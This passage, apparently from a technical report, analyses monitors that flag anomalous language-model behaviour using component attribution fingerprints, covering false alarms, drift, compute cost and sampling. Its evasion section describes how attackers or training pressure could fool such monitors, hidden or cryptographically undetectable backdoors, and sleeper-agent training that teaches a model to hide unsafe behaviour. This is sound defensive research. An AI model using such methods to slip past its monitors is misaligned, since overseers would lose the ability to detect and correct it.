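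If ten inputs in a million are anomalous, 300,000 calibration inputs taken from ordinary traffic would include about three anomalies. An operator who set the threshold just above the highest score in this sample could set it too high to catch similar anomalies later. Checking every input by hand at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, and a reviewer who saw only the text might still approve an answer that came from a bad mechanism.

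Fitting a curve to the scores of a few thousand inputs and extrapolating requires fewer inputs, but the result depends heavily on the shape of the tail, where there is little data. On a bell curve, a threshold 4.26 standard deviations above the average gives a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. If the scores follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, the same threshold gives about 0.14%, or 1,400 false alarms a day instead of ten.

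### When normal traffic changes

New customers bring new topics, languages and tools, and the model may handle them with mechanisms that are unfamiliar but harmless.

In Gao's tests with planted instructions, two monitors that used activations had thresholds calibrated on 100 normal cases to keep false alarms at or below 10%. On 75 new normal cases, the false alarm rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculates that a rate of 18.7% or more would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution.

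A small drift in the scores of normal inputs multiplies false alarms more when the threshold is stricter. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve and their average rises by one standard deviation. A threshold that used to flag 1% of normal inputs now flags 9%, while one that used to flag 0.001% now flags 0.055%, about 55 times as many.

A single popular new feature could have a larger effect. If 1% of a million daily inputs start to use a new tool, and the monitor flags half of those, it raises 5,000 extra false alarms a day. The developer can also cause drift by retraining the model, which changes its weights and therefore its fingerprints. The operator then has to recompute the trusted set and recalibrate the monitor for every new version.

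### Ways to reduce false alarms

A separate threshold for each task would help when some tasks give higher scores than others. Suppose two tasks are equally common, and their normal scores average 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A shared threshold with a 1% false positive rate would be about 5.05, so it would miss an anomaly that scores 4 on the first task. A threshold set for that task alone, at the same false positive rate, would be about 2.33 and would catch it.

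But each threshold needs its own calibration data. A hundred tasks would need about 30 million trusted inputs to support a false-alarm rate of 0.001% on each, and a new task would start with none. Using one threshold for everything, however, can concentrate false alarms on one group of users. In Gao's agent tests, a monitor that read only the visible text flagged 2.7% of normal cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging app Slack.

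Batch scoring is more promising against repeated misuse. Suppose 10,000 accounts each send 100 inputs a day, and each normal input has an independent 1% chance of being flagged. If reviewers look only at accounts with at least six flags in a day, they see about five normal accounts a day instead of 10,000 false alarms. An account that sends 20 anomalous inputs in a day would usually reach six flags even if the monitor caught only half of them.

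Anthropic does something similar with Claude's self-assessments. According to an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), Anthropic's system groups flags by organisation every night, and accounts with several high-risk flags in one day go to the safety team.

False alarms from one account probably aren't independent, which weakens this approach. A company that uses an unfamiliar programming language may trigger false alarms all day and look like a persistent attacker. Batch scoring also doesn't help when a model behaves dangerously only once, or so quickly that a nightly review comes too late.

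A flag could also trigger a second check instead of a human review. Anthropic notes in its description of the *next-generation constitutional classifiers* that the first stage can then have a higher false positive rate, because a false alarm no longer leads directly to a refusal. The second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

Adding a second check that runs only on inputs flagged by the first means running it on far fewer inputs, but the operator still needs as many trusted examples for calibration as with a single check. If the first check flags 5.5% of normal inputs, the second can flag at most 0.016% of those to keep the overall rate at 0.0009%. Supporting the 0.016% rate takes about 18,000 normal inputs that the first check has flagged, and finding them means screening about 330,000 normal inputs.

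When drift causes the false alarms, the operator should instead update the trusted set. Once reviewers decide that a new tool is harmless, the operator can add examples of its use, and the false alarms should stop. But reviewers might also let a bad mechanism into the trusted set, most likely when its output looks innocent.

Updating the trusted set automatically is riskier still. Suppose the operator adds every unflagged input to it, and the monitor misses one anomaly of the same kind each day. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance would change slowly, because one input in a million hardly moves an average. But if the local outlier factor compares each input with its 20 nearest neighbours, about three weeks of missed anomalies could form a cluster dense enough for the next one to look normal.

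An updated average can also miss gradual change. If a mechanism shifts a fingerprint entry by one standard deviation a month, and the operator recalculates the average every month, the entry never looks more than about one standard deviation from normal, even though it has moved six after six months. Keeping the original trusted set as a fixed reference would reveal this shift, but it would also flag every harmless change since the first day, so someone would still have to decide which changes to accept.

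## What it costs to fingerprint live traffic

Fingerprinting every answer with attribution patching would roughly triple the computation a model does, because each fingerprint takes the equivalent of about two more passes over the exchange. Methods that estimate mechanisms more carefully take hundreds or thousands of passes, so an operator could run them on only a small share of traffic.

### Two extra passes per answer

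In a model with N parameters, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass, which computes the output from the input, takes about 2N operations per token. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to compute gradients. If a layer computes y = Wx, and g is the gradient with respect to y, then the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀg. Computing Wᵀg uses each of the layer's weights once, so across all layers it takes about another 2N operations per token. Training also computes the gradients of the weights, which takes a further 2N, but attribution patching only uses the gradients of activations.

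The monitor usually has to repeat the forward pass too. The backward pass needs the activations inside each layer, and systems that serve language models discard most of these once the next layer has used them. The added cost is

2N (repeated forward pass) + 2N (backward pass) = 4N operations per token

compared with 2N for the original answer. The final step, multiplying each gradient by the change in activation, costs almost nothing. For the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, it takes about 131,000 multiplications per token, against 16 billion operations for a forward pass.

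An eight-billion-parameter model does about 24 trillion operations to read a 1,000-token prompt and write a 500-token answer, and fingerprinting that exchange adds 48 trillion. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip peaks at nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the fingerprint would take about 0.12 seconds, and two chips could fingerprint a million such exchanges a day.

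That is the compute needed for one fingerprint of the whole answer, based on the summed log-probability of its tokens. If a head raises the log-probability of one token by 2 and lowers that of another by 2, the effects cancel in the sum and the head's entry is zero. A separate fingerprint for each token avoids this, but each one needs its own backward pass through all the preceding text. In the example, the 500 backward passes and the repeated forward pass would take as much compute as about 418 forward passes. Fingerprinting only the ten tokens at which an agent chooses a tool or a file would take as much as about nine.

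More accurate estimates also take more computation. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the live and replacement activations, with all components moving together, takes about as much as 20 forward passes. Patching each of Llama's heads individually to get exact effects takes 1,024 forward passes.

### Memory, long contexts and delay

For Llama 3.1 8B, the backward pass needs about 3 megabytes of activations per token. A serving system normally keeps only the attention keys and values, about 0.13 megabytes per token. An operator could avoid repeating the forward pass by keeping all the activations, but the example exchange would then occupy about 4.5 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.2. An 80-gigabyte chip could serve far fewer users at once, so rerunning the exchange later would probably cost the operator less.

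With 100,000 tokens of context, the activations would take up about 300 gigabytes, too much for one chip. The usual remedy, called checkpointing, saves only the input to each layer (about 26 gigabytes here) and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This adds another forward pass.

The 2N rule also undercounts operations for long contexts, because attention compares each token with all earlier ones. At 100,000 tokens, these comparisons take about 1.6 times as many operations in Llama 3.1 8B as the weights do. They take twice as many operations in the backward pass as in the forward pass, since both quantities being multiplied are activations and each needs a gradient. At this length, the fingerprint takes about as much computation as 2.6 forward passes, or 3.6 with checkpointing. An operator could save computation by reusing the stored keys and values for a long prompt and fingerprinting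 only what follows it, but the fingerprint would then leave out what the components contributed at the prompt's positions.

In a sparse expert model, a router sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, called experts. N is then the number of parameters each token uses. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 30 billion per token, a fingerprint adds about 120 billion operations per token, though the operator still needs enough memory for the full trillion. The rerun should reuse the router's original choices, because a small rounding difference could send a token to another expert. The gradient doesn't measure what would have happened if the router had chosen differently.

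Delay can rule out a fingerprint even when the total computation is acceptable. The backward pass can't start until the model has produced the output being explained. In a chat, the user may have read most of the answer by then, unless the operator withholds it. A monitor could pause an agent before each action, which is tolerable if the fingerprint takes 0.12 seconds. But with 100,000 tokens of context and checkpointing, it would take about 38 seconds on one H100. The operator would have to spread the work over many chips, check only a few actions, or let the agent continue while the check runs.

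### Measured run times

Nobody seems to have published run times for component fingerprints on live language-model traffic, but researchers have timed several related methods. The slowest, described in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), produces labelled attribution graphs. The last column of the table shows how many chips each method would need, at its measured speed, to keep up with a million inputs a day.

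| Method | Model | Chip | Time per input | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-based detectors (Keenan and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | H100 | about 0.1 s | about 1 |
| Functional attribution (Keenan and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | H100 | 12 s | 140 |
| Functional attribution (Keenan and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | H100 | 26 s | 300 |
| Neuron graphs (Arora and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | H100 | 8.6 s | 100 |
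| Provenance graphs (Ben Hmida and colleagues) | ResNet-20 image classifier | V100 | 15–25 ms | under 1 |
| Labelled attribution graphs (Birardi and Paulo) | Gemma 2 2B | L4 | 14–24 min | 9,700–16,700 |

The chips and inputs differ, so only large gaps between rows mean much. The L4 is also a much slower chip than the H100.

Functional attribution is slow because it runs each input through the model 1,000 times, once for each perturbation of the weights. Llama took 26 seconds per input, or about 26 milliseconds per pass. The 2N rule predicts that time for roughly 640 tokens, a plausible length for a chat prompt and its reply, if the H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed. The rule is less accurate at predicting how running time grows with model size, since Llama has about three times as many parameters as Gemma but took only 2.1 times as long.

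A live input that arrives alone would take much longer than the table suggests. Keenan and colleagues averaged the time over 939 inputs, a third of which were trusted examples. Each perturbation requires a forward pass on each of the 313 trusted examples, plus a gradient step on eight other examples, which takes about as much compute as 24 forward passes. A large batch spreads this work over many inputs, but a single input would need about 338,000 passes, or over an hour on Gemma. The perturbed weights and the losses on the trusted examples don't depend on the live input, so an operator could save and reuse them. For Gemma, 1,000 copies of the weights would take up about 5 terabytes.

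Fewer perturbations may be enough. On an image classifier, accuracy was unstable below 100 perturbations but levelled off at about 250, which cut the time from 120 to 15 milliseconds per image. The same eightfold reduction would cut the language models' times to about 3 and 6.5 seconds per input, but Keenan and colleagues tested using fewer perturbations only on images.

The neuron graphs come from ADAG, the system that found the neurons involved in the pill-advice jailbreak. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition prompts in about six hours on four H100s, after rewriting the tracing software to process gradients in larger batches. A plain fingerprint of a prompt that short should take well under a tenth of a second. A graph takes far longer because it also records how the important neurons influenced one another, which requires many more gradients.

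Birardi and Paulo's 14–24 minutes per graph include steps that a monitor could skip, such as running each feature on several extra prompts to label it. Their method is better suited to reviewing inputs that a monitor has already flagged. They cite an estimate that an experienced person takes about two hours to read one graph. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 flagged inputs a day would take 2,000 person-hours. With their method, 10 to 17 L4 chips could label all the graphs, but someone would still have to decide what the labelled graphs meant.

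Storage can be a constraint even when extraction is quick. The NeuroTrace graphs that Ben Hmida and colleagues extracted take up 0.5–2 megabytes per image, or up to 2 terabytes for a million images. A fingerprint with one 16-bit number for each of Llama's heads takes up 2 kilobytes, so a million would fit in 2 gigabytes.

### Why operation counts can mislead

Ptolemy, the 2020 system for tracing paths through image classifiers, shows that a small increase in arithmetic can add a lot of run time. Tracing a path through AlexNet took at most about 30% more operations, because fewer than 5% of the neurons were important enough to follow. But in ordinary software, Gan and colleagues measured an overhead of 15.4 times the normal run time on AlexNet and 50.7 times on ResNet-50. Chips can do a classifier's multiplications in parallel, but sorting and adding up the contributions is much harder to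 parallelise. The method also had to store every intermediate product, which increased memory use by 9 to 420 times.

Gan and colleagues reduced the overhead by changing both the algorithm and the chip. One version keeps the neurons with large activations and can select them from each finished layer while the chip computes the next. Another avoids sorting by comparing each product with a fixed threshold and storing one bit. With added hardware and a compiler designed for it, run-time overhead fell to as little as 2%, though a version with 10% overhead was more accurate.

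A component fingerprint should suffer less from this problem because its backward pass is mostly large matrix multiplications, which existing chips do well. A monitor that sorts edges or builds a graph for each input could have the same problem as Ptolemy. Special hardware might help, but Gan and colleagues designed theirs for image classifiers, and an operator who rents standard chips can't add it.

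### How the price compares with other monitors

Running 100 probes on each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers would add only about 0.16% to the number of multiplications per token. Mahalanobis distance on activations takes more computation, because each layer's score involves a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Scoring every token at every layer this way would add about 7%, but scoring only the last token of a 1,500-token exchange would add less than 0.01%. An operator would also have to pay to move the activations to the detector and maintain the detector, which could easily cost more than the arithmetic.

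Fingerprinting may cost less than its operation count suggests, because a model generates text one token at a time but can read a finished text in parallel, which uses the chip more efficiently. On October 5, the lowest listed prices for Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were $0.652 per million input tokens and $9.00 per million output tokens, according to *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) on the comparison site ModelIndex.ai. At those prices, a million exchanges of 1,000 input and 500 output tokens cost about $5,150. If the repeated forward pass and the backward pass each cost as much as reading 1,500 input tokens, fingerprinting every exchange would add about $1,960, or 38%.

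This estimate is rough, because list prices aren't costs and a backward pass may run less efficiently than reading. Some providers also serve Kimi K3 with weights compressed to four bits. Software built for fast generation may not support computing gradients, so the operator might need a second copy of the model on other chips. That copy's activations could differ slightly from those of the copy that generated the answer.

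Having another copy of Kimi K3 read a million exchanges and write a 100-token verdict on each would cost about $1,880 at the same prices, almost the same as the fingerprints. An operator who agrees with Goodfire that this kind of review is too expensive at scale should find fingerprinting everything too expensive as well. An operator who already pays for a second model to review every answer could afford fingerprints, but would need evidence that they detect something the reviewing model misses.

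### Checking only part of the traffic

In the two-stage arrangement that Keenan and colleagues suggest, a monitor that reads activations chooses which inputs get the more expensive check. If the first monitor costs c, the second check costs k, and a share p of inputs reaches it, the added computation is

c + p·k

with both costs measured in normal answers. A probe makes c close to zero. If 1% of inputs reach a check that costs 100 normal answers, total computation doubles. If the check costs two normal answers, total computation rises by 2%. The table applies this to the 1,500-token exchange, counting a normal answer as one forward pass over the whole text.

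| Second check | Cost in normal answers | Added computation if 1% of inputs reach it | Share of inputs that fits a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fingerprint for the whole answer | 2 | 2% | 2.5% |
| Fingerprint averaged over ten points | 20 | 20% | 0.25% |
| Functional attribution, 250 perturbations | 250 | 250% | 0.02% |
| A fingerprint for each answer token | 418 | 418% | 0.012% |
| Functional attribution, 1,000 perturbations | 1,000 | 1,000% | 0.005% |
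| Exact patching of 1,024 heads | 1,024 | 1,024% | 0.005% |

The rows for functional attribution apply when the operator saves and reuses the perturbed weights and the trusted losses, or uses batches large enough to make the computation for them negligible. The best-tested version of functional attribution takes about as much computation as patching every attention head exactly. An operator with enough computation for either could therefore choose between functional attribution, which has good results on planted backdoors, and exact patching, which gives a fingerprint with no gradient error.

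The computation saved depends on how many anomalies the operator is willing to miss, because the second check runs only on inputs the first monitor flags. Suppose the first monitor's scores for normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, with the anomalous average three standard deviations higher. A threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs then catches 75% of anomalies. Catching 95% means flagging 8.8% of normal inputs, and catching 99% means flagging 25%. If the second check takes as much computation as two normal answers, these thresholds add 2%, 18% and 50% to the computation. If it takes as much as 100 normal answers, they add 100%, 880% and 2,500%. A second check that takes little computation therefore also lets the operator set a lower threshold for the first monitor and miss fewer anomalies.

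An operator could also choose which inputs to fingerprint by how much harm they could do instead of how suspicious they look. If two of an agent's 50 steps can delete data or send money, fingerprinting only those steps adds about 8% to the agent's compute, assuming all steps are equally long. This covers dangerous steps whose activations look normal, as long as the operator has correctly listed which steps are dangerous.

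Random sampling covers the inputs that neither method selects. Fingerprinting a random 1% of them adds about 2% to total computation. If the fingerprint catches 90% of the anomalies it is applied to, a single act of sabotage has a 0.9% chance of being detected. An anomaly repeated 100 times has a 60% chance of being caught at least once, and one repeated 300 times has a 93% chance. Sampling is useful against persistent misbehaviour but not against a single catastrophic act. It can also reveal that the first monitor is missing a common kind of anomaly, though rare kinds take a long time to show up in the sample. If the first monitor misses one anomaly a day, a 1% sample would catch one about every 111 days.

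Checking after the fact allows much more computation per input, because nobody is waiting for the result. The operator only needs to store the text and the exact version of the weights. At 4 bytes per token, a million 1,500-token exchanges take about 6 gigabytes, whereas storing all their activations would take about 4.5 million gigabytes. For a single suspicious exchange, patching all of Llama's heads exactly would take about a minute on one H100, so an investigator wouldn't need to rely on gradients. The check comes too late to stop the action, but it may show what to look for in other exchanges.

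Fingerprinting an archive of old transcripts takes only about twice as much compute as running a probe on it, whereas on live traffic a probe adds almost no compute. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that involved 481 million transcripts. If each had 2,000 tokens and came from an eight-billion-parameter model, fingerprinting them all would take about 21,000 H100-hours. A probe would take about 11,000 H100-hours, because the original activations are gone and the model has to read every transcript again. Functional attribution, at 26 seconds per transcript, would take one chip about 400 years.

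## Whether the monitor survives deliberate evasion

No published study seems to have tested a language model's attribution fingerprints against someone trying to evade them. In principle, contributions should be harder to fake than activations, but a monitor uses gradient estimates of them, which can be wrong in ways an attacker could exploit. In the closest test, on an image classifier, informed attackers made detection less accurate but didn't defeat it.

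### Who might evade it

A user controls only the input. To evade the monitor, the user would need to know roughly which components it covers and what its trusted inputs look like, and have a way to test whether a change to the input helped. Suppose the monitor has a 99% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. If a user with private copies of the model and the monitor made 200 attempts, there would be an 87% chance that at least one got through. On a live service, the same 200 attempts would raise about 198 flags.

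Someone who tampers with training might be an insider, a data supplier or the publisher of a model that others download. This person controls some of the training data or the weights themselves, and perhaps some of the trusted set. Knowing what kind of detector the operator plans to run would help the tamperer. But the tamperer usually has to act before deployment, and the operator can choose the components, replacement values and trusted inputs afterwards.

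Training can also make a model evade the monitor, even if the model has no information about the monitor. If developers penalise flagged outputs during training, the process may find weights that produce the same bad behaviour with fewer flags. Training can adjust every weight in the model, which gives it far more control than a user has. Developers may also create this pressure by accident, for instance by removing flagged episodes from the training data.

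### Why contributions might be hard to fake

Keenan and colleagues point out that researchers have already defeated activation-based detectors by optimising against them. This is possible partly because a model's activations can change in some ways without affecting its output. In the two-pathway model y = g·a + (1 − g)·b, a can take any value without changing the output when the gate g is 0. But the contribution of a stays at zero. That contribution can reach its trusted value of 3 only if the output depends on a, in which case the input is using the normal pathway.

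Some attribution methods also require the contributions to sum to the difference between the output and a reference output, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls completeness. If an unusual mechanism adds 2 to the output, that 2 has to appear somewhere in the list of contributions. Plain attribution patching doesn't guarantee this.

A fingerprint may be easier to evade than a monitor that reads activations, because it contains far fewer numbers. In each layer of Mistral 7B, an input would have to look normal in only 32 head contributions, compared with 4,096 activations. Each contribution may be harder to control than an activation, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. Even an exact fingerprint misses a new mechanism that uses the same heads to the same degree.

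### Why gradient estimates are easier to fool

Gradient estimates can change sharply while the output hardly changes. Many image classifiers use the function max(0, a), whose slope is 0 when a is negative and 1 when a is positive. Sarpong and Commey explain that the output of such networks changes continuously with the input, but the gradients jump from one value to another.

Suppose the monitor replaces *a* with its trusted average, 3. The table shows what happens when a live activation moves from just below zero to just above it.

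| Live activation | Output | Exact effect of patching | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

The exact effect is stable, so the problem is in the estimate. Most current language models use smoother functions, which would turn the jump into a steep slope.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) starts from the finding that imperceptible changes to an image can drastically alter a real classifier's attributions without changing its prediction. The paper's method limits how strongly credit can concentrate on features with large gradients. It made attributions about 47 times more stable, on average, than the next-best method did. But if the limit is too strict, the method spreads credit so evenly that the attributions no longer distinguish between features. A monitor that smoothed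 its fingerprints would face the same trade-off.

These results concern contributions from pixels. Gradients for internal components pass through many of the same layers, so they are probably unstable too, though perhaps less so. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) provides some related evidence about components in vision models. When a circuit had been checked only on sampled inputs, even tiny changes to those inputs could make it stop matching the full model's behaviour.

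Estimation error also matters more when someone tries to exploit it. The earlier argument that repeatable errors do no harm assumes nobody is choosing inputs on which the error is unusual. An attacker could look for inputs like the one in the logistic example, where the estimate stayed normal even though the component's role had changed.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found a similar weakness in estimates of how training examples affect a model. They describe a simple class of poisoned data that would fool a detector built on standard influence functions but not one built on their more accurate estimator. Functional attribution uses a different estimator and may not have the same weakness, but the result suggests that exact patching could improve security as well as accuracy, at least on the small share of inputs where it is practical.

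### What researchers have tested

EleutherAI studied adversarial images that targeted the classifier, but reports that it didn't test how well the detectors themselves would resist an attack. Ben Hmida and Khan likewise didn't test attackers who try to fool both the classifier and their provenance-graph detector. Their detection rates therefore apply only to attackers who ignore the detector.

Functional attribution detected a backdoor trained to be hard to see in activations. But that model wasn't trained to evade functional attribution, so the result doesn't show that the method would detect a model that was. Keenan and colleagues' main experiments don't include such a model.

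Ptolemy, the system that traces paths through image classifiers, is an exception. Gan and colleagues tested it against attackers with complete knowledge of the classifier and the detector. Ptolemy still detected these attacks, but less accurately than it detected ordinary attacks. Its accuracy fell as the attacks took more of the network's layers into account.

This is encouraging, but the team designed the attacks itself and calls them "best-effort". The attacks didn't optimise the detector's score directly, and the team left more intelligent searches to future work. The team also reports the results only as AUROC, without a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

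*AttriGuard* (2026) reports a more thorough test. Its defence protects AI agents from instructions hidden in the web pages and files they read, by working out whether the user's request or the outside text caused each action. An attacker who knew about the defence had 200 attempts per case, and 500 when one set of tests was repeated. Attacks rarely succeeded even with 500 attempts, and those that did came from cases where the hidden instruction overlapped with the user's own task, which made the cause ambiguous. However, AttriGuard attributes actions to pieces of text, so its success is little evidence that fingerprints of internal components would also withstand evasion.

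### When detection is possible in principle

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that no algorithm can detect by examining the model, however much computation it uses. This theoretical result favors monitoring individual inputs over inspecting a model once before deployment, because a monitor has access to the input that triggers the backdoor.

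Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this advantage as a game:

1. An attacker who knows the detection method chooses a normal function f, which answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function f\* that disagrees with f on x\* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
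4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defense requires a random trigger. If the attacker could choose it, f and f\* could swap roles, and the defender could do no better than guess.

With unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of winning is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(d·ε) )

where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions and Θ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For a neural network, it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender therefore wins reliably if the backdoor changes the answer on far fewer than one input in d.

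In the proof, the defender trains new copies of the model on the suspect model's own answers, then flags the live input if most copies disagree with the suspect model's answer to it. Suppose d is 8 billion and ε is one in a trillion. If each copy learns from 200 billion examples, at least 80% of the copies never see an input on which f and f\* disagree. With an ideal learning method, each copy would be wrong on at most about 4% of inputs.

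This strategy takes far too much computation to run, and it may not work against deception that arises in training. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that a deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's reasoning about its situation, so it isn't random. New copies could also become deceptive during training for the same reasons as the original.

The outlook is worse for a defender with limited computation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a Boolean circuit so well that any efficient defender does barely better than chance. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce that exact construction, but it may produce networks that are hard to interpret in a looser sense. Developers have one advantage, since they can observe the whole training process. In the cryptographic construction,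 a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger.

Christiano and colleagues also give decision trees as an example where looking at the mechanism works very well. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions and stops at a leaf, which gives the output. If the tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 questions deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers must involve a deep leaf, so the defender can flag inputs that reach one. This check takes no more computation than running the tree once.

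But checking each part of a mechanism separately can fail. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a much simpler one on a single input, the trigger, which with 30 variables is one input in about a billion. Yet every gate in the formula receives each possible pattern of its inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no gate does anything unusual on the trigger. In an equivalent version of the formula, one part is true on the trigger but on only about one in 500 million random inputs. This supports the sceptics' point that a monitor's success can depend on how it divides the computation into parts.

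### Defensive practice

The most important precaution is to keep the monitor's score out of training. The blogger thezvi, in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, quotes Anthropic's finding that training meant to remove a backdoor can instead teach the model to recognise its trigger better and so hide the unsafe behaviour. That training targeted the model's outputs, but a penalty on flagged fingerprints could plausibly have the same effect. Retraining on a flagged input, which ARC suggested as a response to deception, carries some of this risk.

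Using the score to reject whole training runs is safer than training against it. Suppose 10% of runs produce a model with a bad mechanism, and the monitor flags 90% of those models and 1% of the others. If the developer discards every flagged model, only 1.1% of the remaining models are bad. If the developer instead trains each flagged model until the flag disappears, nobody can tell whether the bad mechanism disappeared too.

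Developers can also hold some detectors in reserve, as researchers keep test data separate from training data. These detectors shouldn't influence training, the choice of model or the design of the main monitor. Each time developers change something because of a reserve detector's results, that detector becomes less useful as an independent check. No published study seems to have measured how much holding detectors in reserve helps against evasion. A reserve detector that differs from the main one only in its replacement values may fail on the same inputs.

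Combining unlike signals should help more, provided the monitor runs all of them on the same inputs. If two detectors each miss 10% of anomalies independently, flagging an input when either detector does reduces the misses to 1%, though it can nearly double the false alarms. The misses may not stay independent under attack, because an attacker who knows about both detectors can look for inputs that evade both. An operator would therefore have to measure independence on evasive inputs as well as ordinary anomalies.

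Mathematical guarantees exist for some parts of the problem. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times and record how often each pixel ranks among the most important. If the answer is the same in more than a share τ of the noisy copies, the pixel's status provably stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

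R = σ·Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.9, R is 0.32. The guarantee applies to the smoothed ranking and doesn't carry over easily to text, where replacing one word isn't a small change in this sense.

The same group addresses tampering with reference data. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeatedly delete random examples from a dataset, find a circuit each time, and keep only the decisions about components that stay consistent. These decisions provably survive up to

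r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

additions, deletions or replacements, where p is the chance of deleting each example and τ is the required level of agreement. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5.

A monitor could use this approach to protect its trusted set, but only against light tampering. To tolerate 50 replaced examples out of 1,000 at the same τ, each run could keep only about 12 examples on average. The guarantee also covers only whether a component belongs to the circuit, not how much the component contributes, which a fingerprint must include.

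Independent tests could measure what share of attacks a monitor catches at a fixed false positive rate when the attacker knows how it works, which is the most important missing evidence. The operator would set the threshold before the test, and outside testers would receive the monitor's full design and a stated number of attempts. The testers should count only attacks that still produce the harmful behaviour, and should test an activation-based detector at the same false positive rate with the same number of attempts. If the fingerprints caught clearly more attacks than that detector, they could be worth the extra computation even if they were no better at detecting ordinary anomalies.
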